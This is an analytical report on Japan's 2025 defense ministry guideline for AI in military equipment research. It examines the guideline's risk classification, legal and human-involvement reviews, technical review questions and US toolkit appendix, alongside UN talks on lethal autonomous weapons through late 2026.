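# Japan's 2025 Ministry of Defense guideline on responsible AI in weapons research and development

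## What the Guideline is and why Japan wrote it

The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* is a set of rules from Japan's Ministry of Defense for projects that build artificial intelligence (AI) into military equipment. The ministry issued version 1, its first such rules, on June 6, 2025. Under the Guideline, officials sort projects by risk, cancel those that fail a legal and policy review, and put the remaining high-risk ones through repeated technical reviews.

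Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced it that morning and gave two aims, according to the ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). The first was to manage risk appropriately across all of the ministry's research and development programs. The second was to provide predictability for businesses that want to take part in those programs, which Nakatani expected to promote the use of AI in equipment. A company that knows in advance what reviewers will ask has less reason to stay away.

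The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) manages the ministry's equipment projects. Before its founding in October 2015, several organizations and departments shared responsibility for equipment acquisition. ATLA now manages each system from concept study through research, production and operation to disposal. A designated project manager leads each team of civilians and uniformed officers. Jiji Press, in *10 Years On, Japan's Defense Equipment Agency Playing Greater Role* (2025), called the agency a "control tower" for equipment research and exports. ATLA is also looking for partners beyond the established arms makers. In *Message*, its commissioner, Manabu Imakyurei, writes of closer work with research institutions, universities and startups. Such newcomers presumably have the most to gain from published rules.

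### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Much of the Guideline responds to an international debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). States have never agreed on a definition, but the term roughly covers weapons that, once activated, can find, select and attack a target with lethal force without further action by an operator. Critics worry that these weapons might misidentify people or cause deaths for which nobody can be held accountable. Machine learning adds another difficulty because the software derives its rules from data, and even its designers may be unable to explain a given output.

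International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already restricts weapons and their use. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack where the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality), and they must take precautions to limit that harm (precaution). The law also forbids weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Legal checks during weapons development are therefore older than military AI, but each state decides how to carry them out.

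States debate LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for negotiating bans and restrictions on particular weapons. They took up the subject in Geneva in 2014 and handed it to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must retain responsibility. A 2023 report also considered what to prohibit and what to restrict.

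None of this produced a treaty. In August 2024 the UN Secretary-General renewed a call for a legally binding instrument by 2026, as Japan's disarmament delegation noted in *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), an overview of the talks. The deadline passed without one. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that the November 2026 session ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that talks will continue until 2028. The agreed text leaves open whether any future measures will bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Japanese ministry had no international rulebook to copy into its procedures in 2025, so it worked from positions Japan had already taken at home and in Geneva.

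### The 2024 Basic Policy

The domestic starting point is the ministry's first general policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), or "Basic Policy on Promoting the Use of AI". Official translations also call it the AI Strategy. The ministry gave two main reasons for wanting AI, both from the National Defense Strategy of December 2022. The first is that Japan's future defense depends on whether it can adapt to new ways of fighting. The second is that the population is shrinking and aging fast, so the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, must do more with fewer people. The ministry also cited American work on AI for command and control and reports that China is strengthening its unmanned forces with AI.

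It chose seven fields to concentrate on:

- detecting and identifying targets
- gathering and analyzing information
- command and control
- logistics
- unmanned vehicles and aircraft
- cybersecurity
- office work

The ministry wrote that AI supports human judgment in all of them and that humans must stay involved in its use. This is partly because a learned model performs poorly in unprecedented situations and becomes less accurate when conditions in the field differ from its training data. AI also cannot work out which problem needs solving, so people have to do that first.

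For unmanned systems, however, the ministry wants AI to help steer the craft and decide its actions, with the stated aim of increasing the craft's capacity to operate autonomously. Greater autonomy is compatible with assured human involvement only if someone settles, for each project, which decisions the machine may take, and the 2024 Basic Policy did not do that.

In it, the ministry promised to work out how to apply Japan's existing commitments on military AI in research and development, and to write its own guidelines. Japan had declared that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. In November 2023 it had also endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of measures for states. The ministry said it would use the government's civilian AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 as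 one reference, but cautioned that not everything in them suited defense. The Guideline followed eleven months after this promise.

Tomida Haruka, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, described the pressures behind the policy in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Britain and France had published defense AI policies years earlier, so Japan could look slow. AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and Gaza had drawn public attention and led to debate in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Tomida wrote that the forthcoming research guidelines should balance innovation with safety and lower the barriers for private companies. Tomida also argued that reluctance to use AI is a strategic disadvantage where safety concerns can be reasonably managed. Nakatani made a similar argument four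 months later.

### What Japan will not build, and what it wants banned

The other source is a working paper on LAWS that Japan (2024) submitted to the United Nations on May 24, 2024. The General Assembly had asked for states' views the previous December, in a resolution that Austria drafted. The ministry based the Guideline's requirements on this paper.

Japan's commitments about its own conduct vary in strength. It said it "will not" research, develop or operate weapons whose use domestic or international law forbids, but only that it "does not intend" to develop lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement". Its reason was that, "at least in the present moment", such weapons have not necessarily reached the point where they can ensure compliance with humanitarian law. That is a judgment about current technology, and it could change if the technology improves.

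Separately, Japan named two kinds of autonomous weapon whose development and use "must not be permitted internationally". The first is any weapon that cannot be used in accordance with humanitarian law, for instance because it is inherently indiscriminate. The second is any lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement, which Japan described as one that involves no appropriate level of human judgment and that nobody can operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

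Yet Japan did not ask for a treaty. It called for "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", agreed by consensus with the technologically advanced states taking part. This is reasonable, because a ban that the main producers of such weapons ignore would protect few people. But consensus also gives each of those producers a veto, and the outcome of November 2026 shows the drawback. A year earlier, Japan still backed the CCW route in its *Working paper* (2025) for the November 2025 meeting.

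Japan insisted on human involvement while conceding that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention it. It argued that without human involvement, a weapon may not behave as its users intend and may harm civilians unexpectedly. It may also be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result. Because the law places duties on the parties to a conflict and not on machines, there has to be a person who can be held responsible.

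Japan also states in its paper that it does not oppose autonomy as such. It argues that weapons with some autonomous functions, under appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command, can reduce human error, improve compliance with the law and save manpower. Saving manpower matters because Japan's military is short of recruits. Japan favors limits on these weapons' types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their operations, along with mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation.

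This leaves many cases in between. Suppose a crew orders an armed drone boat to attack one class of warship inside a marked area for one hour, and the boat finds and strikes a ship without further input from the crew. The boat fits Japan's description of an autonomous weapon. Whether it operates "completely without human involvement" depends on how much weight the crew's earlier decisions are given, and Japan set no threshold. It said that what counts as meaningful involvement may vary with the weapon, how it is operated and future technology. The ministry carried this open wording over into the Guideline's legal and policy test.

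The Guideline departed from the paper in one respect, by combining LAWS and the responsible military use of AI in a single procedure, with one set of requirements drawn from each. Japan had argued in the paper that states should discuss the two subjects separately, because AI is also used in decision aids and many other systems that are not weapons.

### Scope and legal status

The Guideline covers less than Nakatani's phrase about all research programs suggests, partly because it defines AI as only machine learning software and programs. The ministry explained this choice in the 2024 Basic Policy, saying that software that learns from data, including generative AI, has problems that older programs with hand-written rules do not, such as bias from skewed training data. The definition is a reasonable way to isolate a technical risk, but it fits autonomous weapons poorly because a weapon could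 be highly autonomous and still select its targets entirely by rules that engineers wrote. Such a weapon would fall outside the Guideline, though Japan's general pledge not to develop unlawful weapons would still apply.

In the provisional English translation, the Guideline "primarily targets prototype projects". The Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, uses 原則として, "as a general rule", which makes prototype projects the norm but leaves room for exceptions. The Guideline covers the concept stage through the end of research and development, but not production, operation or maintenance.

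The Guideline sets no fixed rule for projects that had already begun by June 2025. The ministry committed to considering how to handle each one individually, in light of the Guideline's intent and the project's progress. It set no deadline.

The Guideline is ministry guidance, not a statute passed by the Diet, and it contains no penalties. The ministry describes it as a guideline that "implementers should comply with" (実施者が準拠すべき指針) when they plan and carry out projects, and adds that they will design each project flexibly, using its ideas as a guide. It still has force because the ministry decides which of its own projects go ahead and can cancel one that fails review. But the binding legal duties, above all those of humanitarian law, come from other sources and would apply to Japan without the Guideline.

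The ministry also calls the Guideline a "living document" that it plans to update as appropriate, arguing that AI changes too quickly for fixed procedures. The ministry can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them, without a vote in parliament.

### The projects the ministry had in mind

To show what kind of work the rules concern, the ministry pictured four projects in an English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025). The dates are Japanese fiscal years, which start in April:

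| Project | Fiscal years |
|---|---|
| Combat-support unmanned surface vessel | 2024–2030 |
| Unmanned ground vehicle system | 2025–2027 |
| AI for unmanned aircraft | 2022–2027 |
| Long-endurance unmanned underwater vehicle | 2019–2024 |

The Japanese version, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), gives the same dates. By those dates, the underwater project had finished before the Guideline appeared, and work on the surface vessel and the aircraft was in progress. The ground vehicle project belonged to the fiscal year that had begun about two months earlier. At least two of the ministry's examples were therefore candidates for the case-by-case treatment of existing projects.

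They also differ in how close the AI comes to the use of force. The drawing of the ground vehicle system shows machines that gather information, keep watch, carry supplies and move patients, and one that destroys enemy ground vehicles. A presentation from ATLA's air systems research center, *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在*, sets the more ambitious goal of an unmanned aircraft whose AI makes air-combat decisions at least as well as a pilot. The researchers also want the AI to cooperate properly with people, work in real conditions and keep the aircraft as safe to fly as a conventional one.

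## How projects are classified and legally reviewed

Under the Guideline, the ministry classes a project to build a prototype of an AI-equipped system as low-risk or high-risk, or cancels it. Officials first ask what the AI can influence inside the machine. They ask whether the machine would be lawful and under human control only if the AI can influence a weapon.

### The sorting question

Japan's Ministry of Defense classifies projects by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability in the system that contains the equipment. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it assesses its own work without a legal/policy review or a technical review. Every other project goes to the legal/policy review. The ministry cancels a project that fails this review, because such a project "may cause unacceptable consequences". A project that passes is classified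 as high-risk and moves on to the technical review.

A project is classified as high-risk only if it passes the legal/policy review, so the class consists of weapons that Japan is willing to develop under close supervision and excludes those it refuses to develop. In its overview slides, the ministry uses the term more loosely for any project whose AI affects a destructive function.

The guideline measures risk by how close an AI system is to the use of force, regardless of the chance of an accident. Software that steers a heavy truck would be low-risk as long as the truck carried no weapon, even though a failure could kill people. Whether the target is human also doesn't matter. A project to build an AI that aims a gun at incoming drones goes to review because the AI affects a destructive function.

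The ministry did not define "affects" or "destructive capability" (破壊能力). Guns and missiles clearly have such a capability, but it is less clear whether a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link does. The default is cautious, because a project counts as low-risk only if its AI has no effect on a destructive function. The ministry did not name the officials who decide whether a project is low-risk, and it left the detailed review procedures to separate rules. These gaps matter because a project wrongly classified as low-risk gets no legal review.

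### Who reviews, and when

The legal and policy review takes place at the concept stage, before the project starts. Reviewers examine the equipment's planned functions and how the military expects to use it. They sit on an internal body that makes overall decisions about AI-equipped systems, which the ministry calls the 部内ＡＩ会議 ("internal AI council") in its slides. The reviewers must include legal experts and the responsible specialist departments, and they question the office that would carry out the project. Both sides are government officials, which limits how independent the review can be.

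Stopping a project at this point wastes little, because nobody has built anything yet. But the reviewers have only a plan to judge. They can check whether the plan requires a vessel to tell a warship from a ferry, but not whether the software can do so, because in many cases nobody will have trained the model yet.

The ministry tries to close this gap later by using the technical review to check that the prototype can still satisfy Requirement A. It also promises to keep confirming both requirements at milestones until research and development ends. But it did not schedule a second legal/policy review for projects whose concept changes, or set out a procedure for appeals. An office whose project fails could presumably return with a different design, since nothing in the Guideline forbids it.

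### Requirement A-1: lawful use

Requirement A-1 excludes weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The ministry acknowledges that this is not specific to AI, since Japan would not develop an unlawful weapon of any kind. It included the requirement because compliance with humanitarian law has been a focus of the debate about new weapons technology. Reviewers put five questions to the project office, here in simplified form:

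- Does the concept include measures to avoid superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, balancing military necessity against humanitarian considerations?
- Is the equipment meant to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives?
- Does the concept include measures to prevent attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage?
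- Does it allow for precautions, from the choice of a target to the attack itself, that prevent indiscriminate attacks and minimize civilian harm?
- Can the military use the equipment in accordance with the rest of humanitarian law, other applicable international law and Japanese law?

The ministry does not mention Article 36 in the Guideline, but these questions cover many of the same issues as the weapons reviews that the article requires. Adding AI will seldom change the answer on unnecessary suffering, which depends mainly on the munition, but the answer on distinction depends heavily on the AI if the software identifies the targets.

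Proportionality is the hardest legal requirement to automate because the value of a military gain depends on the commander's plan at the time. The ministry asks for measures that prevent disproportionate attacks, but it does not require the machine itself to weigh military gain against civilian harm. A project office could meet this requirement by keeping the weapon away from populated areas or by reserving the decision for an officer.

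The English text is a provisional translation "for reference purposes only", and in two places the ministry's Japanese wording would change how a reviewer applies A-1. In the English text, a project fails if it is "non-compliant" with the law, whereas in the Japanese it fails if compliance cannot be ensured (遵守が確保できない). The Japanese test is stricter because a project can fail even if reviewers have not concluded that the weapon would break the law.

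The Japanese text is more lenient than the translation on distinction. Its test is whether the equipment makes it possible (可能) to distinguish targets and attack only military ones, but the translation omits "possible". A weapon that relies on its operator to tell a soldier from a civilian could therefore meet the Japanese test.

### Requirement A-2: human involvement

Requirement A-2 reflects Japan's policy on autonomous weapons. To apply it, reviewers ask whether the concept allows for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and ensures that the system operates within a responsible chain of human command and control. They also ask whether the project would develop a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement".

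How much this excludes depends partly on whether it is read in Japanese or English. In Japanese, the ministry rules out 人間の関与が及ばない完全自律型致死兵器, literally "fully autonomous lethal weapons that human involvement does not reach". The word for "fully" or "completely" (完全) modifies "autonomous" in the Japanese, but "without human involvement" in the English translation.

The English wording, taken literally, excludes almost nothing, because somebody always deploys a weapon and switches it on, and either act counts as involvement. The Japanese wording more naturally describes how the weapon behaves once it is running, so a weapon can be fully autonomous in that sense even though a person started it.

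But the Japanese phrase is also ambiguous, because Japanese grammar does not show whether "that human involvement does not reach" narrows the category or merely describes it, and the ministry does not settle the point. If it narrows the category, Japan excludes only those fully autonomous lethal weapons that human involvement does not reach; otherwise, Japan excludes all fully autonomous lethal weapons.

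The definition also doesn't logically match the review questions. The ministry defines the excluded weapon as one that involves no appropriate level of human judgment *and* cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. Read literally, this definition covers only weapons that lack both, but a weapon must have both to pass the review question. A weapon with a clear chain of command but too little human judgment would therefore fall outside the definition and still fail the question. The stricter reading is probably right, because the ministry presents the questions as its review criteria.

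The decision therefore depends mostly on what counts as an "appropriate level", which the ministry gives no way to measure. It sets no minimum time for an operator to decide, no maximum number of weapons per operator and no list of decisions that only people may make. Japan had already declined to set a threshold in its 2024 working paper, so the reviewers must choose one for each project.

The word "lethal" narrows A-2 further. A system that only shoots down drones must go through the review because it has destructive capability, but A-2 does not clearly rule it out, even if no human takes part in its operation.

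### An illustration

Two hypothetical projects show how the classification and review process works. One is a supply vehicle whose AI only steers. The other is an armed unmanned vessel whose AI identifies targets, but a remote operator must confirm each one before the vessel fires.

| Step | Supply vehicle | Armed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI's output affect a destructive function? | No, the vehicle has no weapon | Yes, it influences what the weapon fires at |
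| Legal/policy review | None | Before the project starts |
| Result | Low-risk | High-risk if it passes, canceled if it fails |
| Later checks | Self-assessment by the project office | Technical reviews at milestones |

For the vessel, reviewers would want to know what happens when the software cannot recognize a ship, and whether the operator can see fishing boats near the target and call off an attack. If the answers were good, the concept would probably pass, because a human operator uses judgment to confirm every attack and is accountable to a commander.

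The designers might expect enemy jamming and let the vessel keep attacking after it loses radio contact. It would then attack without the operator's confirmation when it is hardest to supervise. Reviewers would have to decide whether limits the crew set beforehand, such as an area and a time, amount to enough human judgment. If the concept had no such limits and nobody could recall the vessel, it should fail A-2. The ministry would then cancel the project, which would never have been "high-risk" in the Guideline's terms.

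The supply vehicle could also change category if engineers mounted a gun on it that a soldier aims and fires by remote control. The AI would still only steer, but steering determines what the gun can reach. It is unclear from the ministry's wording whether this counts as affecting the gun, so a careful official would send the project to review.

### Cases near the line

Software that recommends targets but has no connection to a weapon may avoid the review, depending on what "the system" means. For example, a program might search satellite images and give headquarters staff a list of suggested targets, which they pass to an artillery unit by telephone. If "the system" means only the program and its computers, it contains no destructive function and the project is low-risk, but if it means the whole chain from satellite to gun, the project goes to review. The English phrase "the system in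 which the equipment is included" suggests the broader reading, while the Japanese has only システム内 ("within the system").

This may be the most serious weakness in the question used to sort projects. A staff officer who accepts a long list of suggested targets under time pressure may exercise less judgment than the vessel's operator, who has to confirm every shot. Yet the program that suggests the targets could go through self-assessment alone.

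The lawyer Arimoto (2025) defines three standard terms in *軍事AIに関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, an overview of international work on military AI. With a human "in the loop", the AI cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the AI decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. Arimoto writes that calls to ban LAWS mainly concern weapons that leave the human out of the loop.

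By that standard, a veto is enough to keep a weapon from operating "completely without human involvement". Whether it provides an appropriate level of judgment depends on how it works in practice. A person watching one slow vessel has time to look at the target and think, but a person watching twenty fast drones, with two seconds to stop each attack, cannot use the veto meaningfully. Reviewers who applied the word "appropriate" strictly would approve the vessel and reject the drones, but the text does not require them to do so.

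A weapon that selects its own target after a human launches it fits the usual description of LAWS. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also uses it in a Japanese summary of the 2024 working paper. However, A-2 excludes only some of the weapons that fit this description.

Since Japan accepts autonomous functions within limits, the outcome should depend on how tightly the launch decision limits what the weapon can do afterwards. In the earlier drone boat example, the crew made most of the important decisions because it set the class of target, the area and the time. An officer who releases a weapon for a week against anything it classifies as hostile makes very few of those decisions. Many real designs will fall between these two, and the ministry has published no examples showing which it would accept.

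### A requirement open to revision

The ministry states that A-2 reflects Japan's "current policy stance" and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan believes it should rely on. This revision clause does not specify whether the rules should become stricter or looser. A-1 has no such clause, since it mostly restates existing law.

International discussions advanced only slightly at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The members instructed their Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS, so the group will now draft the document itself. In 2023 they had asked it only for "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states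 now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The fullest account of the decision is a Japanese news article, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on March 1, 2027, and report to the members in 2028. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.

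Løvold (2026), who writes for an advocacy group, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that earlier in the week a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters gave way over the final night. At around two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both had been removed by half past three. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the United States had argued beforehand for a non-binding document, which it said states could update more easily and apply without waiting for ratification.

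For A-2, the elements that the experts agreed on September 4, 2026, and the conference formally endorsed, may be more useful. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary, they describe LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing. This test is more practical than "completely without human involvement" because a reviewer can check who decides what the weapon will hit and when.

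However, the ministry could not simply copy this test into A-2 as a ban. A-2 is vague, but it rules out building some weapons. The elements instead call for limits on the weapons they describe, such as on target types, duration and area, and for a means of deactivating them where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior nobody can predict, but neither is in the text.

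Japan's role in the November decision is unclear. Japan attended the conference, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun could not find any Japanese statement in the published conference documents. Before the conference, the Delegation of Japan said it attached particular importance to norms on LAWS that are "both universal and effective". This is close to Japan's 2024 position in favor of effective rather than legally binding rules. The outcome fits that position because it keeps the United States, Russia and China in the talks and postpones the question of whether the rules will be legally binding.

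Nihon Jiji Shimbun argued that Japan's approach makes sense for a country whose neighbors might stay outside a binding protocol, which would then restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. But it noted that the position dates from before the experts agreed on their elements and before the American proposal. It called on the government to say by March 2027 whether it still holds that position, what rules it wants and which states it wants to include.

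## The technical review and its match with the Political Declaration

The technical review examines the prototype that engineers build after a high-risk system's concept passes the legal/policy review. Japan's Ministry of Defense checks whether the prototype has the functions it needs to keep satisfying Requirement A in real operations, and whether the project office has reduced the risks appropriately. For the armed vessel in the earlier example, the project office would have to show that the screen, the radio link and the recognition software let the operator confirm each target properly.

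### Milestones and reviewers

The ministry gives four example milestones for the review: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. Reviewers ask the same questions each time, but the evidence should improve from plans at the first review to test results at the last. But by then the ministry will have paid for the prototype and may be reluctant to reject it.

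The reviewers are ministry personnel with specialist knowledge of AI, who question the project office. They ask outside experts for opinions "as necessary", so they can complete a review without hearing from anyone outside the ministry. The ministry's overview slides show these experts as private-sector advisers, while the reviewers and the project manager all work for the government.

A project that fails the legal and policy review ends, but the guideline doesn't specify what happens to one that fails the technical review. Presumably the ministry would withhold design approval, or permission to begin testing, until the office had corrected the fault.

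### What the reviewers ask

Requirement B has seven parts, with seventeen questions in all. In simplified form, they are:

| Requirement | Questions |
|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Can operators intervene and take control at the right time and to the right degree? Are the roles of the AI and the operator clear? Is the operator's responsibility clear? |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Can operators learn how the AI behaves and where it performs well? Does the design guard against excessive reliance? Is there a way to correct faults that operators notice while monitoring the system? |
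| B-3 Fairness | Are there fairness requirements for the data? Has the office confirmed that the model's bias is within an acceptable level, and is there a way to correct problems? |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Are the methods, data and algorithms clear enough for someone to verify them later? Who in the development team, including its companies, is accountable for explaining them? |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Does testing use a variety of metrics? Has the office considered using data that simulates operations throughout development? Does connected equipment stay reliable? Is the AI easy to maintain? Has the office considered security controls? |
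| B-6 Safety | Is there a safety mechanism to reduce malfunctions and serious failures or accidents? |
| B-7 Law | Has the office considered measures to keep operations within international law, domestic law and internal regulations? |

Requirement A-2 does not settle how much human judgment is enough, a question that B-1 also concerns. Technical reviewers can ask for measurements. For the armed vessel, testers could time how long an operator needs to examine a target, or present false targets and count how many the operator rejects. An operator who approves nearly all the false targets is adding little judgment. The ministry does not require such a test, but reviewers could cite B-1 as a reason to ask for one.

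Fairness matters in a weapon because biased data can get people killed. If engineers trained the vessel's software mostly on pictures of large ships in clear weather, it might misidentify small fishing boats in rain. B-4 would matter after such a mistake because investigators would need to know which data the engineers had used. Companies did much of the engineering work, so B-4 also affects how much they must disclose about their data.

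The ministry sets no numerical pass marks. Bias must not exceed "an acceptable level", which the ministry does not define, and there is no maximum error rate for identifying targets. A single limit would make little sense for both a supply vehicle and a fighter drone. However, the ministry could have required each project to set its own limits before testing, so that no office could choose them after seeing the results. Without that rule, companies know what reviewers will ask but not which answers will pass, so they gain only part of the predictability that Nakatani promised.

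Some questions are also easy to satisfy. In three of them, on operational data, security and legal compliance, reviewers ask only whether the office has "considered" a measure (検討されているか). If the security question is read literally, an office could consider security controls, decide against them and still answer yes. The general statement of B-5 is stricter because it calls for tests of security as well as reliability, and a careful panel would hold the office to that.

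### Tools from the US Defense Department

In an appendix, the ministry shows how a project office could check Requirement B with the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of software and guides from the US Defense Department. The appendix is reference material, so no project has to use it. The ministry lists fourteen tools for B-2 to B-6 but none for B-1 or B-7, perhaps because software can do little to determine who is responsible or whether an attack is lawful.

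One of the simplest is the Trust in Autonomous Systems Test, a questionnaire with nine items such as "I understand the system's limitations". It measures how much people trust a system, which helps with B-2. Reviewers need to compare the score with the system's actual performance, because a high score from operators of software that often fails is a warning that they rely on it too much.

Drift detection software compares the data a system now receives with the data it was trained on, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Winter fog might trigger the alarm on a vessel whose AI was trained on summer images. The alarm means that earlier test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't prove that the AI is making mistakes.

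A tool called EQUI(NE2) estimates the uncertainty of each prediction using a confidence score and an outlier score, which indicates how much the input differs from normal data. The outlier score is useful because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the categories it was trained on. A model trained only on warships and ferries will label an oil platform as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. A high outlier score would give the operator reason to distrust that label.

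The appendix also makes the "variety of metrics" in B-5 more concrete by listing nine aspects of performance that the US department recommends testing, including accuracy, processing speed, resistance to attack and how well the training data represents real operations. It again gives no target values. Some of the tools are poorly suited to weapons. FairML, for instance, analyzes how a model's predictions relate to attributes such as gender and race, which would help with software that screens personnel but not software that recognizes ships.

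Using American tools helps an ally because shared tests would make it easier for each side to trust the other's equipment. An April 2025 commentary from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, warned that allies who develop military AI separately may end up with systems that cannot work together. It urged Japan to include responsible AI in its joint planning with the United States.

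The disadvantage is that Japan depends on another government's priorities. The ministry cites a toolkit guide from October 2023, and it is unclear whether the US department still maintains the toolkit. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Most of the tools are open-source, and several come from other organizations, such as IBM and Hugging Face, so many would probably remain available if the department abandoned the toolkit. Project offices would then have to check for themselves which tools were still up to date.

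### Self-assessment and the role of operators

Low-risk projects face the same seventeen questions, but the project office answers them itself, at progress meetings or on other suitable occasions. The ministry compares this to its conventional risk management. Self-review may be enough for a supply truck, but it is less reassuring for the target-suggesting software discussed earlier, because the project office would judge for itself whether staff might rely too much on the software.

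For all projects, the ministry recommends involving the armed forces from the concept stage, including future users, units that supply training data and units that will maintain the equipment. It also suggests repeatedly lending prototypes to units for trials and improving them based on the results. Because AI performance depends on where and how people use it, operators may find faults that engineers miss. For example, a crew would know that fishing boats gather in a certain strait at night and could ask for tests there. The ministry calls this involvement "effective" (有効) but does not require it.

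The trials are also meant to reduce the risks to a level that units can manage. The units then take over risk management from the developers, and the Guideline's procedures end at that point.

### The Political Declaration and its standing

The ministry also wanted its rules to be consistent with the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States announced in February 2023. The declaration contains ten measures, labeled A to J, that endorsing states promise to implement when they develop, deploy or use military AI. They also promise to publish "appropriate information" on how they do so, and Japan partly kept that promise by publishing the Guideline.

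In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each measure of the non-binding Declaration, which Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop. They point out that the Declaration covers far more than weapons, including payroll, recruitment and intelligence systems. The Guideline covers only equipment, so Japan would need other rules to apply the measures to all its military AI.

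Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. Japan was among 45 countries that had joined by November 2023 (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*). The total was 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024), and the Japanese ministry counted 58 in December 2024. It has probably changed little since then, because the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

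The United States has since opposed related work at the United Nations. In November 2025, it and Russia voted against two resolutions calling for more scrutiny of military AI, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The US *Explanation of vote* rejected any UN attempt to control AI but welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The United States had already claimed to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

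Neither statement mentioned the Declaration or announced a withdrawal from it. Japan's commitment does not depend on American leadership. But with the meetings suspended, Japan has lost a forum in which other endorsing states could compare its procedures with their own.

Another forum, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is still active but weaker than before. The Netherlands and South Korea led the creation of this series of summits for governments, companies and researchers. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the final document at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, compared with about sixty at each of the earlier summits. According to delegates in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), some governments hesitated because of tensions between the United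 States and Europe.

Japan endorsed the document, while the United States and China did not. The list of endorsing states in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July. A fourth summit is uncertain, according to RSIS (2026).

### Ten measures compared with the Guideline

The Guideline reprints the Declaration's ten measures but does not pair them with the ministry's own steps. The pairings and assessments below are therefore this report's interpretation.

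| Measure | Nearest step in the Guideline | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement the principles | The Guideline as a whole | Partial: research and development only |
| B. Ensure lawful use, and consider using AI to protect civilians better | Legal/policy review; B-7 | Close on lawful use; no step for the second part |
| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | Legal/policy review | Uncertain |
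| D. Minimize unintended bias | B-3 | Close |
| E. Ensure that personnel take appropriate care | B-1; both reviews | Partial: little on conduct in use |
| F. Make methods and data auditable by defense personnel | B-4 | Close |
| G. Train those who use AI or approve its use | B-2 | Partial: design, not training |
| H. Define uses clearly and design for them | Legal/policy review; B-1 | Fairly close for high-risk systems |
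| I. Test and assure AI throughout its life cycle | B-5; technical review | Close until development ends |
| J. Provide safeguards, such as deactivation | B-6; B-1 | Close in purpose |

Even the close matches differ in detail. The Declaration refers to "unintended" bias because, as Steene and Jenks explain, some bias is deliberate, for instance when software favors soldiers with language skills for promotion. The Japanese ministry aims to minimize "undue and harmful" bias, which could include deliberately tuning a weapon to treat doubtful ships as hostile so that it misses fewer enemies.

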